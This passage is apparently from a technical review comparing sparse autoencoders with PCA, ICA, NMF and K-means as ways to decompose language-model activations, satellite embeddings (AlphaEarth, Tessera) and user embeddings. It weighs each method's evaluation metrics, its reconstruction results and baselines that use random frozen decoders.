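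The perturbation score does carry some information. When Chanin shuffled the atoms of a Gemma autoencoder so that each latent had the wrong one, sparse probing and the automated interpretability score hardly changed, but the perturbation score at N = 10 dropped from 0.046 to 0.004. Unlike the other two, it tests whether a latent's atom matches what activates the latent. However, Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024) reports that autoencoders for a trained language model scored higher than those for a random one on most measures, but not on this one. It warns that this comparison is unreliable because the probes on the random model started from a much lower accuracy.

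Chanin advises against using targeted probe perturbation and a related test that removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. In the artificial data, that test ranked 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders above a perfect one. The most reliable measure apart from reconstruction error was a version of sparse probing with the 113 tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, but even this had trouble distinguishing similar autoencoders. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and say that the perturbation results should not be read on their own. Running ICA on the 113 tasks would be a better test of ICA's features.

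### Overlap with autoencoder atoms

For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the closest atom in a public autoencoder for the same layer. Most components had a moderately similar atom, a few had a close match, and some had none. The table gives the lowest, middle and highest cosine similarities among the 50 audited components from each model.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
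| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The middle values are well above the roughly 0.15 expected by chance in GPT-2 Small. But two training runs of the same autoencoder agree far more. Many latents reached the cosine of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match, while none of the 50 Qwen components reaches it.

Cosines can understate the agreement between an ICA component and its nearest atom. The "after" component had a cosine of only 0.44 with its nearest atom, but that atom's latent was the most active on the component's top example. In the three examples with the lowest cosines, the nearest atom's latent was inactive. One of these components responded to the word "water", and the second annotator had supported its label. An ICA component can therefore be readable without matching any single latent.

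The two methods also behave differently within a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a check at a bank, one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while the strongest latents mostly peaked at one token. The example is a single chosen sentence, but the ICA component's broader activity is what one would expect from a method without a sparsity penalty.

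Comparing latents with ICA components can help correct the latents' labels. Neuronpedia described one Gemma latent as responding to encouragement, but its nearest ICA component concerned stories about women. The latent's activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 41 on a sentence about a man who loves cars, football and video games. Changing the interests lowered the activity more than changing the pronoun did, so "stories about women" is also an incomplete description.

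### No more components than dimensions

ICA can't return more components than the activations have dimensions, even when it converges well. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so if a layer represents 10,000 features, at least 9,232 have no component of their own. Splitting each component into two halves helps only when two features lie in opposite directions. If ICA converges on a layer only after the program has halved the number of components, the layer has even fewer axes, and converting its scores back into activations loses information.

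Liu and Han suggest trying versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions, but they haven't tested any. They recommend ordinary ICA as a low-compute first look at a model, to help researchers decide which layers justify training a large sparse autoencoder.

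## Satellite embeddings: sparse autoencoders against PCA, ICA and NMF

Liu and Han needed annotators to decide what an ICA component in a language model means. Satellite embeddings allow a more direct check, because maps already show what is on the ground at each place. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Vitus Benson, Fanny Yang and Markus Reichstein, November 2026) uses such maps to compare raw axes, three classical methods and several sparse autoencoders.

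They used two public sets of embeddings, each with one vector per year for every 10-meter square of land (a pixel). AlphaEarth, from Google DeepMind, has 64 dimensions, and Tessera has 128. Both models condense a year of optical and radar images into each vector. A Tessera vector depends only on its own pixel, while an AlphaEarth vector also depends on the surrounding ones.

### What a raw satellite axis responds to

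One term in AlphaEarth's training objective spreads the embeddings evenly over a sphere by pushing the dot products between different embeddings toward zero (Brown, Kazmierski et al., *AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025). Like word2vec's objective, this term stays the same when all the embeddings are rotated together, so it doesn't favor readable axes.

Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, cite earlier work by Rahman in which single AlphaEarth axes did correlate with identifiable properties of the land surface. But one axis can correlate with several properties, which makes it hard to interpret.

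Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, examined axis 47 of Tessera in Iowa. Of the 2% of pixels with the lowest values on this axis, 93% were corn, and of the 2% with the highest values, 68% were developed land. They also trained a TopK autoencoder on embeddings from the region. One of its latents was active on 40% of the same area, and 91% of those pixels were corn, compared with 45% of the area as a whole. The latent therefore covered about four-fifths of the corn.

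A latent with a clear meaning isn't always a better detector than a raw axis. The corn latent identified corn better than a fixed raw axis in 71 of 100 Corn Belt areas, and a similar latent for soy beat a raw axis in 98.

### Counting the concepts on an axis

Benson and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 patches of land from around the world, each 640 meters across, and tested them on another 100,000. Their L1, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders each had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per pixel. They also included a baseline from work on language models, in which the decoder is frozen so that its atoms stay random.

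The classical methods, which included PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), had as many components as the embedding has dimensions. NMF describes each vector as a sum of non-negative atoms with non-negative weights. Because embeddings contain negative numbers, the researchers subtracted each axis's minimum before applying NMF.

The reference concepts came from 14 maps of land cover, soils, landforms and similar categories. Many of these maps have their own class for water or forest, so Benson and colleagues sorted the classes into 20 concept groups. For each axis and class, they drew up to 2,500 pixels from the class and as many from outside it. They then computed the AUC, the chance that a random pixel from the class has a higher value on the axis than a random pixel from outside it. Low values on a class are also informative, so they treated an AUC of 0.2 as 0.8. An axis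 aligns with a class if the result is at least 0.65. It aligns with a group if it aligns with any class in the group, so an axis that stands for one concept should align with only one group.

The threshold of 0.65 is low for a dense axis. If the values inside and outside a class are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation, their means need to differ by only about half a standard deviation to reach it. An axis that tracked only temperature would probably align with ice, conifer forest and several soils, and so count as polysemantic. Some groups, such as wetlands and peat soils, also occur together on the ground.

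Raw AlphaEarth axes aligned with a median of 12 of the 20 groups, and PCA components aligned with a median of 9. On Tessera, the medians were 9 for raw axes and 4 for PCA components. By contrast, 88% of the Matryoshka latents on AlphaEarth aligned with at most one group.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Of the 672 latents that separated at least one class slightly better than chance, 80% aligned with no group. Of the other 136, about 54 (8% of the 672) aligned with exactly one group and about 82 with several, so most latents that matched any concept on the maps matched more than one. A latent that matched none might represent something the maps leave out, or it might not represent anything a person could name.

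The frozen-decoder baseline scored 89%. It also had more aligned latents (234), slightly over half of which aligned with exactly one group. On Tessera, it scored 97%, compared with 93% for the Matryoshka autoencoder.

### Why sparsity alone lowers the count

Suppose a latent is active on a share p of a class's pixels and nowhere else. Pick one pixel from the class and one from outside it. With probability p, the pixel from the class has the higher value. Otherwise both values are zero, and a tie counts as half. So

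AUC = p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

and reaching 0.65 requires p = 0.30. Even a latent that never responds to anything else must be active on 30% of the class.

With 16 of 1,024 latents active per pixel, the average latent is active on only 1.6% of pixels. It can cover 30% of a class only if that class occupies at most about 5% of the land. If a class occupied a quarter of the land, an average latent active only on that class would cover about 6% of it and have an AUC of 0.53. The average latent therefore can't align with a common class, even if it is active nowhere else, and the same is true of random atoms. This limit didn't apply to the corn latent in Iowa because Young and Keshav trained a separate dictionary for each region, so one latent could be active on a large part of an area.

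The same limit helps explain why raw axes were better detectors. For each concept group, Benson and colleagues selected the aligned latent and the aligned raw axis that matched the fewest other groups. The selected latents matched only their own group, while the raw axes matched a median of 8. But the raw axes separated their own group better, with an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the latents. By the formula above, a latent active on half of a group and nowhere else scores 0.75.

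The researchers report how many of the 159 map classes on AlphaEarth had at least one aligned axis, but they don't give median counts for ICA or NMF.

| Representation | Classes covered, AlphaEarth | Classes covered, Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw axes | 147 | 127 |
| PCA | 143 | 123 |
| ICA | 128 | 94 |
| NMF | 114 | 122 |
| L1 autoencoder | 87 | 45 |
| BatchTopK | 116 | 80 |
| Matryoshka | 126 | 98 |
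| Frozen decoder | 110 | not tested |

The 64 raw axes of AlphaEarth cover more classes than any autoencoder's 1,024 latents. ICA covers fewer classes than PCA, perhaps because its axes are more specialized, but coverage alone can't show that. Training the BatchTopK dictionary raises coverage only from 110 classes, with a frozen decoder, to 116, and each figure comes from a single run.

Another test that included ICA measured how similar the patches on which an axis is strongly active look in satellite images. An axis with the same value everywhere would score 0.262. Raw axes scored 0.265, ICA 0.262, the frozen decoder 0.437 and the trained autoencoders 0.463 to 0.472. Training helped, but the frozen decoder achieved more than 80% of the trained autoencoders' gain over the raw axes.

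This test is unfair to ICA. It rescales each axis to run from 0 to 1 and weights every pair of patches by the product of their values. On an ICA axis with two tails, ordinary patches end up well above 0, so they outweigh the few extreme ones that might give the axis its meaning. Setting small values to zero before scoring would have made the comparison fairer.

### What a learned dictionary adds

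Training made a large difference to reconstruction. The table shows how much variance each method explains with about 16 values per pixel. Some methods use the same 16 components for every pixel, while others choose them separately for each pixel.

| Method | Components | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw axes | same for all pixels | 33% | 12% |
| NMF | same for all pixels | 68% | 50% |
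| PCA or ICA | same for all pixels | 70% | 52% |
| Raw axes | chosen per pixel | 71% | 49% |
| Frozen decoder | chosen per pixel | 78% | 53% |
| PCA | chosen per pixel | 88% | 72% |
| L1 autoencoder | chosen per pixel | 93% | 83% |
| Matryoshka | chosen per pixel | 97% | 91% |
| BatchTopK | chosen per pixel | 97% | 92% |

On AlphaEarth, the random dictionary leaves 22% of the variance unexplained, about eight times the 2.7% that BatchTopK leaves. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on Gemma, the frozen decoder left only about three times as much unexplained as the trained autoencoder.

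The most active Matryoshka latents partly duplicate the leading principal components. Six latents carried 40% of the code's total squared activity. For five of the six leading components, the closest atom in the dictionary belonged to one of these latents, with cosines of 0.51 to 0.79. The best of 1,024 random directions would reach a cosine of about 0.41. Because a latent can't be negative, it covers only one end of a component. The leading components vary mainly between distant regions, so the most active latents mostly encode which part of the world a pixel is in.

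Benson and colleagues also tested whether sparse codes can be used to detect when a model is unreliable in a new place. They fitted a linear model of tree height in one area, applied it elsewhere, and checked whether pixels that differed more from the training data had larger errors. On AlphaEarth, distances between learned BatchTopK codes ranked the errors better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 of 88 tests. Sparse codes from random atoms beat the raw embeddings in 75. On Tessera, the learned codes beat the raw embeddings in 75 tests and the random ones did in 57. When the model predicted elevation instead, the learned codes did better in only about half the tests on either embedding.

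Young and Keshav offer stronger evidence that particular latents carry information about real events. They selected 32 latents that became active on land burned in California's 2021 Dixie Fire. Removing their contribution from the embeddings lowered a linear probe's accuracy at detecting the burn by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random latents had almost no effect. Across several kinds of disturbance on six continents, they also used latents selected on some events to date the others, and 85% of those were dated to the expected year or pair of years. Random sets of latents did worse in every setting, but they came from the same trained dictionaries, so the experiments show that the selected latents track these events without showing that a dictionary of random atoms would have failed to.

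### Fixed components and chosen components

Benson and colleagues call their main comparison "matched sparsity" because every method describes a pixel with 16 numbers. PCA always uses its first 16 components. ICA fits 16 components within the space those span, so it explains exactly as much as PCA, and the result provides no information about ICA's axes. The autoencoders can use a different 16 of their 1,024 atoms for each pixel.

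Choosing axes separately for each pixel helps even without a better dictionary. Suppose half of all pixels lie along one axis and half along another, at equal distances on both sides of the average. A method that keeps one fixed axis explains half the variance, while one that keeps the better axis for each pixel explains all of it with the same two axes.

In an appendix, Benson and colleagues also selected PCA components separately for each pixel, keeping the 16 largest coefficients out of all 64 or 128. This closed about two-thirds of the gap to BatchTopK on AlphaEarth and half of it on Tessera. On AlphaEarth, even the raw embedding axes, selected per pixel, explained as much variance as the first 16 principal components. PCA with per-pixel selection also beat the frozen random decoder, so it is the tougher baseline for reconstruction.

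BatchTopK still did better, leaving 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained compared with 12% for PCA with free choice. Part of the remaining advantage may exist because PCA's axes are chosen to maximize variance rather than sparsity. The comparison didn't include a rotation trained to give sparse codes, such as the one Kubaty and colleagues used on image embeddings.

Counting non-zero values also leaves out the bits needed to specify which atoms they belong to. Choosing 16 atoms out of 1,024 takes about 116 bits, compared with 49 bits for 16 axes out of 64 and none for a fixed set. A whole AlphaEarth embedding takes up 512 bits. Someone reading the codes also needs labels for 1,024 atoms instead of 64 axes.

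The advantage over PCA also depends on the embedding. AlphaEarth suits PCA fairly well because its variance is concentrated in relatively few principal components. Rahman and colleagues measured this over the continental United States by dividing the square of the summed component variances by the sum of their squares. They got 13.3, where equal variances would give 64. On the 768-dimensional Copernicus-FM embedding, Benson and colleagues found that PCA with 185 fixed components explained 93% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 95%.

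### User embeddings with sparse baselines

In another study from November 2026, *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues made the classical methods sparse before comparing them. They analyzed vectors that summarize what a person has bought or watched. They set the small PCA and ICA values to zero until each user had as many non-zero values as with the autoencoder. They did the same for K-means, which groups users into clusters and describes each user by their similarity to the cluster centers.

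The first test used 100,000 imaginary shoppers whose interests were known. Each had a mixture of two to six interests out of 75, such as coffee or dogs, and a language model wrote their purchase histories. The researchers trained a transformer on these histories and took a 256-dimensional embedding of each shopper from it. They then trained an L1 autoencoder with 300 latents on the embeddings.

The table shows how closely each method recovered a shopper's mixture (by cosine), how many interests had an atom pointing roughly the same way (a cosine of at least 0.7), and the median correlation between an axis and its best-matching interest.

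| Method | Mixture recovered | Interests found | Correlation per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.58 | 97% | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder, similar latents merged | 0.54 | 95% | 0.54 |
| ICA | 0.53 | 59% | 0.62 |
| K-means | 0.45 | 52% | 0.30 |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0% | 0.17 |

The best possible linear readout would have recovered the mixtures with a cosine of 0.78. The autoencoder came closest to this limit and found far more of the interests, but single ICA axes matched the interests they captured best. The autoencoder often split an interest among several latents, and merging them only partly fixed this. ICA did even better when Kozaczuk and colleagues averaged the vectors of the products each person bought and projected the result onto fewer dimensions. With 48 or more dimensions, it recovered the mixtures better than the autoencoder. However, the imaginary shoppers' interests were nearly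 independent, which suits ICA better than real data would.

The autoencoder also had more chances to match an interest, because it had 300 latents while PCA and ICA had at most 75 components. On the averaged vectors, K-means with 512 clusters found more interests than the autoencoder in up to 48 dimensions.

The second test used real purchases by about 5,000 people in the United States and film ratings by about 6,000. A language model named each latent or component, and another picked the ones relevant to a request such as "new parent". The researchers then ranked people by their activity on those latents or components. The table shows how many times more common people who fit the request were at the top of the ranking than in the whole group. SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers that produced embeddings from the film ratings.

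| Task | Autoencoder | ICA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: product interests | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 |
| Purchases: life events | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 |
| Films: SASRec | 2.53 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Films: BERT4Rec | 2.38 | 2.08 | 2.41 |

Choosing ICA components separately for each person nearly removed the autoencoder's advantage on the purchase data, where the sparse ICA codes left 8.3% of the variance unexplained and the autoencoder 7.5%. On the film data, the ICA codes still left more than 34% unexplained, compared with at most about 4% for the autoencoder. The film embeddings come from nonlinear networks, while the purchase embeddings are close to a linear summary of product counts. The film autoencoder also had 1,024 latents, compared with 256 ICA components.

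Some of the autoencoder's lead in finding people comes from the names given to its latents. When Kozaczuk and colleagues repeated the evaluation of one training run with Llama 3.3 70B as the naming model, the lead over ICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. K-means did about as well as the autoencoder on films, so a sparse code can be useful for this task without an autoencoder's atoms.

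On the artificial data, Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested a soft-frozen decoder, whose atoms must stay close to their random starting directions. It performed about as well as the trained autoencoder only when the embeddings had few dimensions. They didn't test it on the real purchases and films, so we can't tell how much the autoencoder's success there depends on learned atoms.
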